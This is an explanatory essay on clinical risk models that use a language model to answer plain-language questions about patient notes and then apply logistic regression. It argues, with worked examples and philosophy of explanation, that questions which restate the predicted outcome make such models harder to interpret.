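# Interpretability versus predictive power when explanatory features are chosen to predict the outcome

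## Predicting from the answers to written questions

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Many of these models are short weighted sums that assign points for factors such as age and kidney disease, then convert the total into a risk. Clinicians tend to prefer these sums to more powerful models that nobody can follow, because anyone can look at a weight and object to it. But much of the important information about a patient is in free text, such as admission notes and X-ray reports, and somebody has to read that text and record the inputs before the score can be calculated.

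A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read each patient's records and answer a fixed list of plain-language questions about the patient. A simple formula then turns the answers into a prediction. The outcome that the formula predicts is the *target*. Each answer, stored as a number, is a *feature*, and the language model is the *extractor*. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) built a system of this kind for hospital records, called *CHiLL* ("Crafting High-Level Latents").

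### From a note to a probability

Take a patient in intensive care and, as the target, death during the hospital stay. For this task McInerney and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and gave the system only the notes from the first 48 hours. Suppose the notes describe a woman with long-standing kidney disease, an enlarged heart on the chest X-ray, and a fever that the night doctor thinks may come from an infection of the blood. (The woman and her numbers are made up; the formulas are CHiLL's.)

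Someone who knows the field first writes a list of questions, and the same list is used for every patient. CHiLL's list for mortality had twelve. Ten asked about the most common diagnosis codes in the training data, in the form "Does this mean the patient has ...?" The researchers added two more, which asked whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. Four questions are enough for the woman above: does she have chronic kidney disease, does she have an enlarged heart, does she have a blood infection, and did she come in for a planned operation?

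The extractor then receives the text together with one question at a time. A language model works by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and CHiLL takes the answer straight from those probabilities. The simpler version is a yes/no feature. For question number *n*,

$$f_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if "yes" is the most probable next token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

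The other version keeps the extractor's uncertainty. It divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no":

$$f_n = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Suppose the extractor gives "yes" a probability of 0.48 and "no" 0.32 for the blood infection, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The yes/no feature is 1, as it would be if the notes included a positive blood culture. The graded feature is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.32), or 0.60. This measures the extractor's confidence and does not mean that 60% of patients with such notes turn out to have an infection. It still holds more information than a 1, and the graded features predicted better than the yes/no features on all four of CHiLL's tasks.

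Notes are often longer than the extractor can process at once. CHiLL therefore cuts the text into at most four chunks of up to 512 tokens, asks every question of every chunk, and keeps the highest value for each question. If the three chunks of the woman's notes give 0.10, 0.60 and 0.25 for the infection, the feature is 0.60. Taking the highest value works well for questions about whether something is present, since one mention is enough, but badly for others. For example, "Is the patient free of pain?" would get a high value if one chunk described a single comfortable hour, even if the patient was in pain for the rest of the two days.

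Last comes the logistic regression, the standard formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability. It multiplies each feature by a *coefficient* (its weight), adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot f), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *f* is the list of features, *w* is the list of coefficients, and *w·f* is the sum of their products. In practice there is also an intercept, a constant added regardless of the answers. A program fits the coefficients to data from past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. It looks for the values that make the recorded deaths and survivals most probable, with a penalty that discourages very large coefficients. The extractor does not change during fitting. It is called "zero-shot" because it has not been trained on labelled examples of these questions.

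### Reading one prediction

The second stage is attractive because each answer contributes separately to the prediction, by its coefficient times its feature value, so a reader can compare the contributions.

| Question | Feature value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease? | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Enlarged heart? | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Blood infection? | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
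| Planned operation? | 0.10 | −1.2 | −0.12 |
| Intercept | | | −3.00 |
| Total | | | −1.10 |

A total of −1.10 gives a probability of about 25%. With every feature at zero, the intercept alone would give about 5%, and the possible infection accounts for more of the increase than any other answer. Contributions add up on the log-odds scale, so each one multiplies the odds of death, and the infection's 0.90 multiplies them by about 2.5. A doctor who knows that the blood cultures came back negative can set that feature to zero and redo the sum, which lowers the predicted risk to about 12%.

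The model uses the same coefficient for every patient, but the contribution also depends on the patient's feature value. An answer with a huge coefficient contributes nothing for a patient whose feature value is zero. Coefficients also depend on which other questions are in the list. If the list held a second question about kidney failure, the two would share the weight, and neither coefficient alone would show how much kidney failure matters to the prediction.

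McInerney and colleagues describe two cases from chest X-ray reports in which inspecting each answer's contribution revealed an error that the final probability alone would not have revealed. In one, the model predicted edema (fluid in the lungs) where the reference label was negative. A radiologist looked at the largest contributions, which came from answers about fluid in the air sacs, and found that they described the report accurately. After rereading the report, the radiologist concluded that the label was wrong. In the other, the model correctly predicted pneumonia, but a question about consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) counted against the diagnosis. The extractor had given consolidation a high value, but the second stage had wrongly given it a negative coefficient.

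Other text models can end in the same formula and still be much harder to interpret. A word-count model has one coefficient per word, and the largest one CHiLL was compared with had 30,000. When that model predicted mortality, its weights were spread almost evenly across the words, scoring 10.27 on a measure of evenness where 30,000 equal weights would score 10.3. CHiLL's own mortality model concentrated its weights more, scoring 1.13 where equal weights would score about 2.6, but its weights for hospital readmission were also nearly even. CHiLL's clearer advantage is that it has only twelve weights, few enough for a person to read.

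A neural text encoder such as BERT is even harder to interpret. It turns the note into 768 unnamed numbers, so a coefficient on the 312th means nothing to a clinician. Asking the language model to predict the target directly leaves no coefficients to inspect. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024) classes direct prediction as having no inherent interpretability, unlike a logistic regression on extracted features, which has positive and negative coefficients.

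### The stage that stays closed

Only the second stage is transparent. The table shows how an infection value of 0.60 affected the prediction, but not how the extractor arrived at 0.60, because the extractor is a neural network as opaque as any of the alternatives. McInerney and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. In their own work, hardening of the coronary arteries had one of the top coefficients when they predicted readmission from extracted answers, but not when they used the hospital's recorded diagnosis codes instead. They suspected that the extractor had misjudged the feature, but someone who saw only the first set of coefficients might have taken the result for a fact about heart disease.

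CHiLL's extractor, Flan-T5-XXL, is now obsolete. The researchers chose it partly because it ran on a single graphics card, so patient records never had to leave the building. Newer models read records far better. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the open model Llama-3.1-70B answered clinical questions with 95.3% accuracy. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with free-text answers drawn from a median of 400 notes per patient. In a sample of the models' answers, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the record, yet the best model still left out about a fifth of the facts that a complete answer needed. The test did not involve yes/no features, but it suggests checking the "no" answers for errors, because a fact that the extractor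 overlooks would usually be recorded as a "no". A more accurate extractor makes fewer mistakes, but it is no more open to inspection than Flan-T5 was.

### Concept bottleneck models

CHiLL is a concept bottleneck model, one of a family that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named and studied in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). These models have the form *f(g(x))*, where *g* maps an input *x* to a set of human-readable concepts and *f* predicts the target from those concepts alone. In the paper's main medical example, *g* scores a knee X-ray on ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and *f* turns those scores into a grade of arthritis. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct the score and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues trace the idea back to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals, which end-to-end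 neural networks soon beat on accuracy.

They compared three ways of training the two functions. The first fits each separately, using the true concept values for *f*. The second fits *g* first and then fits *f* to *g*'s outputs, including its mistakes. The third fits both together, which lets the target reshape the concepts. CHiLL is closest to the second, except that it doesn't train *g*. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) treats questions to a language model as concepts in this sense. One of its examples is "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?", and its formula is the same logistic regression with an intercept.

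Correcting a concept changes the model's prediction, but it doesn't show what would happen if the concept changed in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling. If arthritis makes knees swell, swelling would be a good predictor of arthritis and a model could rightly give it a large coefficient, but making a knee swell would not cause arthritis. A coefficient in such a model measures how useful an answer is for prediction, given the other answers. The answer may concern a cause of the target, an effect of it, or something merely correlated with it.

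Later systems vary both stages, and some lose part of what made the design readable. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) turns each admission note into answers to 50 questions, but then passes the answers to a second language model, so there are no coefficients to read. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) has a language model fill in a form about a child with stomach pain, and a large collection of decision trees estimates the risk of appendicitis from the form. Outside medicine, *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses yes/no answers to predict how the brain responds to language. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to describe texts of any kind. Its finest level has 13,914 questions, a list about as hard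 to read as a vocabulary, and much of the work goes into replacing many specific questions with a few general ones.

### Scoring the predictions

The usual measure of how well such models predict is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose the woman above, with her predicted risk of 0.25, is one of five patients. She and another patient, with a risk of 0.60, die in hospital. The three who survive had risks of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Pairing each death with each survivor gives six pairs. The 0.60 is higher than all three survivors' risks, and the 0.25 is higher than two of them, so the model puts five of the six pairs in the right order. Its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

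The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not on their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a patient in grave danger would then appear safe. They recommend checking separately whether the predicted risks match the observed rates, and say that no AUROC is high enough to establish that a model is useful.

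The AUROC also doesn't depend on what the questions mean, which matters when questions are chosen for how well they predict. In ClinStructor, a language model proposes 20 questions for each of 1,000 notes and rates how important each is for predicting death, and the 50 with the highest combined ratings are kept. Feng and colleagues swap one question for another according to how well each helps to predict outcomes in held-out data. Choosing questions by hand can lead to the same problem. In *Paging Dr. GPT*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2025) began with questions about each organ system and ended with three general ones, because the three predicted equally well. One of the three was "What is the patient's risk of death?", and death was the outcome they were trying to predict. Selecting features for how well they predict an outcome can therefore produce a feature that is itself a prediction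 of that outcome.

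## Why a question that restates the outcome explains little

McInerney and colleagues raise this problem in their discussion of CHiLL's limitations, where they ask whether interpretability and predictive power can conflict. Their example is a mortality model that includes the question "Is the patient at risk of death?" The answer will probably correlate strongly with who dies. When they had Flan-T5 predict death directly, with no second stage, it reached an AUROC of 0.816, about the same as the 0.806 of their full list of twelve questions. But the question only paraphrases the prediction task. Someone who learns that the predicted risk is high because the extractor answered "yes" still doesn't know what in the notes led to that answer. The explanation they need now lies in the extractor, which nobody can inspect the way they can inspect the formula.

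They advise asking about things that correlate with the target but are distinct from it. A question of this kind is a *distinct question*. A *restating question* asks for the target in other words.

Whether a question restates the target depends on the target as well as the wording. "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" does not restate the target in a model of mortality, and McInerney and colleagues give it as an example of something a doctor could probably verify from the record. The same question was on their list when they predicted cardiomegaly, the medical word for an enlarged heart, from chest X-ray reports. They dropped two other targets from that experiment, consolidation and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), because a question on the list matched each one exactly.

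### Two models with the same predictions

A made-up example shows what a question that restates the outcome leaves out. Of 1,000 patients, some are in shock (their organs are getting too little blood), some have cancer, and some have both. Nothing else in their records affects their chance of dying.

| Condition | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 700 | 28 | 4% |
| Shock only | 150 | 30 | 20% |
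| Cancer only | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Both | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Model A's only question is about the patient's risk of death. Suppose the extractor answers it perfectly, giving 0.04, 0.20 or 0.60 depending on the patient's group. If the answer enters the model as log-odds, the best coefficient is 1 and the best intercept is 0, so the prediction equals the answer.

Model B asks whether the patient is in shock and whether the patient has cancer, and stores each answer as 0 or 1. The odds of death are 1 to 24 for a patient with neither condition, 1 to 4 for a patient with one, and 3 to 2 for a patient with both. Each condition therefore multiplies the odds by 6, which adds ln 6, or 1.79, to the log-odds:

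$$\text{log-odds of death} = -3.18 + 1.79 \times \text{shock} + 1.79 \times \text{cancer}$$

This formula also gives 4%, 20%, 20% and 60%. Both models give every patient the same predicted risk, so they have the same AUROC. Pairing each of the 108 patients who died with each of the 892 who survived makes 96,336 pairs. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in 59,760 pairs. The two risks were equal in 29,416 pairs, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (59,760 + 14,708)/96,336, or 0.773. Calibration would also be the same for both models, as would any other measure that uses only the predicted risks and the outcomes.

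Both models give a 20% risk to a man who is in shock but has no cancer and to a woman who has cancer but is not in shock. Model A's only explanation for either patient is a risk answer of 0.20. In Model B, the man's extra risk comes from shock and the woman's from cancer. Only Model B gives any hint that a doctor would treat these two patients very differently.

The two models predict equally well, so someone who picked questions by AUROC alone would have no reason to prefer Model B. Someone who also wanted a short list would choose Model A, which needs only one question.

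### Why the other answers have nothing to add

The tie between the models is one case of a general result. Let *Y* be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, let *x* be everything in the patient's record, and let *r(x)* = P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) be the true probability of death given that record. No prediction from the record can be more accurate on average than *r(x)*. A perfect question that restates the outcome would return *r(x)*.

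Suppose a doctor knows the whole record. Being told *r(x)* as well changes nothing, because the record already determines it:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x,\ r(x)) = P(Y=1 \mid x) = r(x)$$

Now suppose the doctor has lost the record and knows only that *r* equals some value ρ, say 0.20. Many different records could have that value, but the probability of death is ρ for every one of them, so the average is ρ too:

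$$P(Y=1 \mid r(X)=\rho) = E[\,r(X) \mid r(X)=\rho\,] = \rho$$

The doctor with the record and the doctor without it make the same prediction, because *Y* is independent of *x* given *r(x)*. Statisticians call a score with this property *sufficient*. The extractor computes every answer from *x*, so no further question about the record can improve the prediction. In the example, 250 patients have a risk of 20%. Learning which of them are in shock doesn't help predict who will die, because the death rate is 20% among both the shock patients (30 of 150) and the cancer patients (20 of 100).

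The proof holds whatever the question means. If shock were the only thing in the record that affected survival, the answer about shock would also be sufficient, and it would still be informative. Sufficiency therefore does not explain why a restating question is empty. The result does show that once the model includes an answer that perfectly restates the outcome, predictive accuracy gives no reason to add an informative question.

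Researchers who study treatments use this property on purpose. Hansen (2008), in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*, proposed a way to compare treated and untreated patients when nobody assigned the treatment at random. The treated patients may have been sicker to begin with, so a fair comparison needs patients who would have done equally well under the same care. A *prognostic score* compresses a patient's measured characteristics into a summary of how the patient would do under some reference treatment, such as standard care. Nguyen and Debray (2019), in *The use of prognostic scores for causal inference with general treatment regimes*, write the condition as

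$$Y_0 \perp X \mid \psi(X)$$

where *Y*₀ is the outcome under the reference treatment, ψ is the score, and ⊥ means "is independent of". If every patient in the data received that treatment, *r(x)* is a score of this kind. Researchers can then compare patients with equal scores and need not match them on every characteristic, provided that they have measured all the characteristics that matter. The score balances the patients' prognosis, as Nguyen and Debray put it, and not the characteristics themselves. A shock patient and a cancer patient with the same outlook count as a match. That is convenient for estimating the effect of a treatment, and it is exactly the loss of detail that makes Model A hard to learn from.

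The score is sufficient for the outcome under the reference treatment, but not necessarily under a different one, which matters when doctors choose treatments. Nguyen and Debray show that if a treatment helps some patients more than others, the score needs to be combined with whatever characteristic changes the treatment's effect. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate from shock and does nothing for cancer. Among the 250 patients with a 20% risk, a doctor with Model B could treat the 150 who are in shock and expect to prevent 15 deaths. A doctor with only Model A would have to treat all 250 to prevent the same 15.

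### What the risk answer is good for

Model A is still useful for triage, where a well-calibrated risk estimate may be enough. It ranks patients in the same order as Model B, so a ward that only has to decide whom to see first loses nothing by using it. Fitting a coefficient and an intercept to the risk answer can also correct an extractor that consistently overestimates risk or is overconfident, bringing the predicted risks closer to the observed death rates.

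Model A is better described as direct prediction with a correction on top. It looks like the interpretable models of the previous section because it has a coefficient, but that coefficient measures the spread of the extractor's risk judgements. A value of 1 means the spread is about right, and a value of 0.5 means the judgements are too extreme. Neither value gives any information about what makes patients die.

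### When the risk answer is only approximate

Real extractors do not return *r(x)*. On CHiLL's mortality task, Flan-T5's direct prediction reached an AUROC of 0.816, while a BERT model that McInerney and colleagues trained on labelled cases reached 0.874 from the same kind of notes. The notes evidently contained information that Flan-T5's direct answer missed, and other questions could have recovered some of it.

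There is an exact limit to how much they could recover. Write *r̂* for the extractor's imperfect answer, after any correction for over- or underconfidence, and *L* for the average log loss, the error measure that logistic regression minimises. Then

$$I(Y; X \mid \hat r) = L(\hat r) - L(r)$$

The left side is the information about the outcome that remains in the record once the risk answer is known. The right side is how far the risk answer falls short of the best possible prediction. So the better a restating question predicts the outcome, the less information all the other questions combined can add.

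Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) reached a related result in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. They asked how much the outcome can still depend on a person's group, such as sex or race, among people with the same score. Under conditions they call reasonable, the score's excess error over the best possible score puts an upper bound on this dependence. For a mortality model, the group could be patients in shock.

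Other questions can also improve the prediction when the answer is rounded to yes or no, even if the extractor's underlying probabilities are perfect. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* makes the same point about groups of people, where true probabilities generally lose the property once a threshold turns them into two classes. If the extractor in the example answers "yes" for every risk of 20% or more, it does so for 300 patients. Among them, 30% of those in shock die, compared with 20% of the others, so the question about shock helps again. Rounding also lowers the risk answer's own AUROC from 0.773 to 0.747.

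A question that imperfectly restates the outcome can still do harm in a longer list. The distinct questions keep some of the weight, but how much depends on the extractor's mistakes. The table below shows four models of the same 1,000 patients. In the last row, the extractor accounts for shock but not cancer when it estimates the risk of death, so it gives 30% for everyone in shock and 6% for everyone else.

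| Model | Coefficient of risk answer | Coefficient of shock | Coefficient of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: risk answer only | 1.00 | – | – |
| B: shock and cancer | – | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| All three, perfect risk answer | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| All three, risk answer that overlooks cancer | 0.74 | 0.39 | 1.79 |

All four models make the same predictions. In the last two, many sets of coefficients fit equally well, so the table gives the ones that a very small penalty on squared coefficients would select, with the risk answer entered as log-odds. Adding a perfect risk answer to Model B cuts the coefficients of shock and cancer from 1.79 to 0.24. A reader would conclude that shock multiplies the odds of death by about 1.3, when the true figure is 6.

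The last row is worse because it misleads readers about which condition matters more. Cancer's coefficient is more than four times that of shock, although the two are equally dangerous. The gap reflects what the extractor missed when estimating the risk, but the coefficients don't show this. Adding a question that restates the outcome to a good list can therefore make the useful answers misleading, without any change in accuracy to alert the designer.

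### Opium and its power to cause sleep

Seventeenth-century writers were already mocking explanations like Model A's. In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors examining a candidate for their profession ask him why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it contains a "dormitive virtue", a power "whose nature it is to make the senses drowsy", and the chorus declares him worthy to join. The French essay *Vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012) notes that such jokes were popular at the time. Pascal mocked the opening virtue of a key and the attractive virtue of a hook, though he was far from rejecting the idea of causal powers altogether. According to the essay, the fault lies in describing a power only by its result.

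In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, Taylor sorts philosophers' complaints about the candidate's answer. Two of them depend on what the dormitive virtue is taken to be. If it is only the fact that opium reliably causes sleep, the explanation is circular. Joseph Glanvill, writing in 1665 about the claim that fire burns because of its heat, called that kind of answer "an empty dry return to the Question". If the virtue is instead a separate thing inside the opium, the explanation avoids circularity but is mysterious, because all anyone knows about this thing is that it causes sleep.

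The same two complaints apply to the risk answer. If it states the patient's probability of dying, it only restates the prediction. It can also be treated as a separate number that the extractor produced, and the prediction does depend on that number, but nobody can see where it came from.

Taylor also notes in the candidate's favor that his answer at least directs attention to the opium, and away from the sleepers and their surroundings. Some philosophers who work on dispositions (the tendencies of things to behave in certain ways) accept explanations with much the same structure. Taylor thinks the verdict depends partly on the setting. In a clinic, people usually want a mechanism because it shows them where to intervene. For opium, part of the mechanism is that substances such as morphine bind to receptors in the brain.

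Even this limited defence barely helps a question that restates the outcome. The candidate identified one substance among several possible causes of sleep, but an extractor's answer of "yes, this patient is at risk of death" does not identify anything in the record, where the reader already knew the reason lay.

### Explanations that contain what they explain

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim tried to make the complaint about circularity precise. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), they say that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and particular facts, and that the facts must not be enough on their own. For example, the law of gravitation and the fact that Mary is blonde and blue-eyed together imply that Mary is blonde, but they don't explain her hair color, because the fact implies it without the law. Hempel and Oppenheim call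 this complete self-explanation.

Hempel and Oppenheim add a second rule because some empty explanations pass the first. The second rule is that it must be possible to verify the particular facts in an explanation without verifying the event it explains. Otherwise nobody could have used those facts to predict the event, and they think a full explanation must make that prediction possible.

How badly Model A breaks these rules depends on what it is supposed to explain. If the question is why the *model* predicts a risk of 20%, Model A is as empty as the explanation of Mary's hair, because it deduces a risk of 20% from a risk of 20%. If the question is why the *patient* died, the fault is less complete. A patient can be at risk and survive, so "at risk of death" doesn't logically contain the death, and the extractor's answer is available before the outcome. But nobody can open the chart and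 confirm that the risk was 20%. The only check is to wait, and then count the deaths among many patients with the same answer. McInerney and colleagues make much the same point when they say that being at risk of death is not directly verifiable, because it is necessarily a prediction. (Hempel and Oppenheim limited their analysis to laws without exceptions and left statistical laws for later, so their rules apply to a mortality model only by analogy.)

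A sceptic can reply that every good predictor overlaps with the outcome to some degree. For example, a doctor who says a patient is in shock partly means that the patient may die of it. On this view, a question that restates the outcome differs from other useful features only in overlapping with the outcome much more.

Hempel and Oppenheim's own analysis supports the sceptic on the facts. They prove that when an explanation of a particular event cannot do without a particular fact, that fact always shares some content with the event. For example, if it were a law that everyone in shock dies, a patient's death could be explained by the fact that the patient was in shock. Nothing seems wrong with this explanation, yet "the patient was in shock" and "the patient died" share content because both imply "the patient was in shock or died". A rule against all overlap would rule out every such explanation.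 Hempel and Oppenheim considered setting a permitted amount but decided against it, because ordinary usage gives no guidance on where to put the line and an arbitrary line would gain them nothing.

So overlap is a poor test of whether a feature explains anything. Hempel and Oppenheim's rule about verification is more useful. For example, a nurse can establish on the first day, from blood pressure and other signs, that a patient is in shock without knowing whether the patient will live. Some cases will still be borderline, such as CHiLL's question about whether the condition is life-threatening, because closeness to the outcome is a matter of degree.

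### Checking, disputing and acting

Model B's answers also come from an extractor, which is as opaque as Model A's. McInerney and colleagues also point out that a designer cannot easily verify whether an extracted answer tracks the intended property. An answer about shock, for example, might partly reflect how ill the patient seems overall.

The extractor still has much more to do in Model A than in Model B. For Model A, it has to find the shock and the cancer, estimate how dangerous each one is, and combine the two estimates into a single number. For Model B, it only has to find the shock and the cancer. The model's weights come from the records of who died, and anyone can read those weights. A person can also check the findings without understanding how the extractor works. In CHiLL's X-ray experiment, a radiologist read 50 reports and marked which of the 105 features applied to each. The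 researchers scored the extractor against these labels, but no radiologist could have produced similar labels for the risk of death.

McInerney and colleagues warn that clinicians may not promptly check even answers that are easy to verify, and that unchecked answers may bias them. Hospitals are busy, and an explanation that makes medical sense is easy to accept even when the extractor has misread the notes.

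When someone does check, they can also dispute a specific finding if the question is distinct from the outcome. Suppose a doctor finds that the "yes" for shock in Model B came from a line about an earlier admission. The doctor can change that answer to "no", and the predicted risk falls from 20% to 4%. In Model A, the doctor can only enter a different risk of death, which the model then returns as its prediction.

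The answer about shock also suggests what to do next, which the answer about risk cannot. But Model B's coefficients are correlations, so they do not show that treating shock would save the patient. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a similar case, in which a critic explains features of an artist's work by the artist's neurosis. They say that such an incomplete explanation may at best indicate a correlation and a direction for further research; Model A does not provide even that.

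A reader can also dispute a coefficient, and sometimes learn something about the data from it. One of CHiLL's X-ray models predicted atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Among its features was "apical lucency", a dark area at the top of the lung that suggests a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). A pneumothorax can cause atelectasis, so the feature should have had a positive coefficient, but its coefficient was negative. McInerney and colleagues suspect that this reflects how radiologists write reports. A pneumothorax is so urgent that a radiologist who finds one may not look for atelectasis or mention it. If the feature had instead been whether the patient had atelectasis, its coefficient would probably have been large and positive, and nobody would have had a reason to look into it.

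## Deciding how close a question may come to the outcome

The advice of McInerney and colleagues to ask distinct questions is enough for the easy cases. Under it, a model of mortality can include a question about an enlarged heart but not one about the risk of death. Many useful questions fall between these two. For example, anyone can check the chart for a do-not-resuscitate order (an instruction not to restart the patient's heart if it stops), but doctors mostly write these orders for patients they think may die. Shock is a medical finding, but it is also a common last stage before death.

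The table sorts questions for a model of death in hospital by how each one relates to the death.

| Relation to the death | Example | What a "yes" can explain | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judgement, reworded | Is the patient unlikely to survive this stay? | Nothing beyond the prediction | Someone who only needs a ranking |
| Part of the definition | Has a doctor declared the patient brain-dead? | Why the record counts the patient as dead | Someone checking the records |
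| A clinician's recorded expectation | Is there a do-not-resuscitate order? | What the staff expected, or what the patient wanted | Someone outside the treating team |
| Consequence of the death | Has the hospital arranged an autopsy? | Nothing about why the patient died | Someone looking for unrecorded deaths |
| Intermediate state | Is the patient in shock? | How the patient is in danger now | A doctor who can treat it |
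| Earlier condition or cause | Does the patient have chronic kidney disease? | Why this patient was vulnerable | A doctor planning care, or a researcher studying prevention |

The order is rough, and it doesn't follow predictive power. An autopsy predicts death better than any opinion about risk could.

Questions that are part of the outcome's definition are easy to spot when a model predicts death, but harder when it predicts a diagnosis. One official US definition of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, requires two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction. A question about failing kidneys is therefore part of the target in a model of sepsis, though it would be an ordinary medical question in a model of mortality. *Label leakage unmasked* describes a plainer case in autism screening. In two public datasets, the answers to a short questionnaire determine who counts as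 at risk, and researchers have trained models to predict that risk from the same answers. Such a model relearns the questionnaire's scoring rule, so its explanations could show how the questionnaire is scored but nothing about autism.

Intermediate states and earlier causes are both distinct from death, but including both in a model can hide the effect of the earlier causes. In a hypothetical example, half of all patients with a blood infection go into shock, compared with a tenth of other patients. Of the patients in shock, 40% die, compared with 5% of everyone else, and the infection does all its harm through shock. Then 22.5% of infected patients die and 8.5% of the others, so in a model with only the infection question, a "yes" multiplies the odds of death by 3.1. Adding a question about shock reduces the infection's coefficient to zero, because patients in shock die at the same rate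 with or without an infection, as do patients not in shock. The predictions improve, and a doctor at the bedside may be satisfied, since shock is the emergency. But a team that wants to prevent deaths would wrongly conclude from this model that infections don't matter.

Deciding whether something is a cause still takes medical judgement, because software can't yet settle it from the data alone. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) ran three algorithms that search hospital data for the causes of outcomes such as death. When they gave language models only the features that the algorithms selected, the predictions improved little. They attribute this mainly to the algorithms' strict assumptions, which clinical data often violate. Language models were more useful for correcting the algorithms' lists of causes.

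### A doctor's opinion as an item in a score

Doctors had to decide how close a question may come to the outcome long before they had language models. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that lodges in the arteries of the lung. It can kill, but its main symptoms, breathlessness and chest pain, have many milder causes. Doctors use short scores to decide who needs a scan. *Performance of 4 Clinical Decision Rules in the Diagnostic Management* (Douma, Mos and colleagues, 2011) lists the items in two common ones, the Wells score and the revised Geneva score.

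| Item | Wells points | Revised Geneva points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier clot in a deep vein or the lung | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fast heart rate | 1.5 (over 100) | 3 (75–94) or 5 (95 or more) |
| Surgery in the past month | 1.5 (or immobility) | 2 (or a fracture) |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | 2 |
| Active cancer | 1 | 2 |
| Signs of a clot in the leg | 3 | 3 for pain in one leg, 4 for swelling and pain on pressing the vein |
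| Age over 65 | – | 1 |
| Another diagnosis is less likely than embolism | 3 | – |
| Embolism counts as "likely" | above 4 | above 5 |

For the last Wells item, the doctor judges how likely embolism is, which is what the score is meant to estimate. For example, a 50-year-old woman has a heart rate of 110, had an operation last week and has none of the other signs. She has 3 Wells points, so embolism is classed as unlikely. If her doctor thinks embolism is the best explanation, she has 6 points and it is classed as likely. Half of those points come from the doctor's opinion, and the score doesn't record the reason for it. Her 7 points on the revised Geneva score all come from her heart rate and her operation.

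The doctor's opinion is a good predictor of embolism. van Maanen, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physicians' intuitive risk estimation*, pooled the records of 20,770 patients from 16 studies. Of the patients whose doctor thought embolism the most likely diagnosis, 28.8% had one, compared with 9.1% of the others. The opinion had a sensitivity of 74% (the share of patients with an embolism whose doctor thought it most likely) and a specificity of 61% (the share of patients without one whose doctor did not). The AUROC of a single yes/no answer is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the opinion alone has an AUROC of about 0.68.

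Some of that power duplicates the other items. Klok, Zidane and colleagues (2008), in *The physician's estimation 'alternative diagnosis is less likely than pulmonary embolism'*, studied 3,306 patients, of whom 61% received the three points for the doctor's opinion. Each further point from the rest of the score multiplied the odds of receiving those three points by 1.2, so a patient with three points from other items would have 1.7 times the odds of a patient with none. This modest effect suggests that most of the opinion came from things the other items don't record.

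Neither study measured how much accuracy the whole score would lose without the opinion. The nearest test is a comparison with a score that never included it. Douma and colleagues had doctors fill in the Wells score, the revised Geneva score and a simplified version of each for the same 807 patients, 23% of whom had an embolism. The scores gave conflicting classifications for roughly 30% of the patients. But doctors rule out an embolism by combining a score with the D-dimer test, a blood test whose normal result makes a clot less likely. Combined with a normal D-dimer, each score ruled out embolism in 22% to 24% of patients and missed one case.

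The comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the doctor's opinion, because the blood test also helped rule out embolism and the scores differ in more than one item. It does show that, for ruling out embolism, a list of findings could replace a list that included the doctor's conclusion. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, considers neither simplified score superior, but notes that the Geneva score may be more reproducible because all its items are objective.

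A test used in palliative care, the care of people with serious illness, goes further by relying entirely on the clinician's opinion. In this test, called the "surprise question", clinicians say whether they would be surprised if the patient died within the next year.

The surprise question prompts a clinician to consider whether a patient needs a conversation about care near the end of life. It explains as little as "Is the patient at risk of death?", but it isn't meant to explain, and the clinician who answers it already has reasons and can state them if asked.

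### Features that record what the staff already believe

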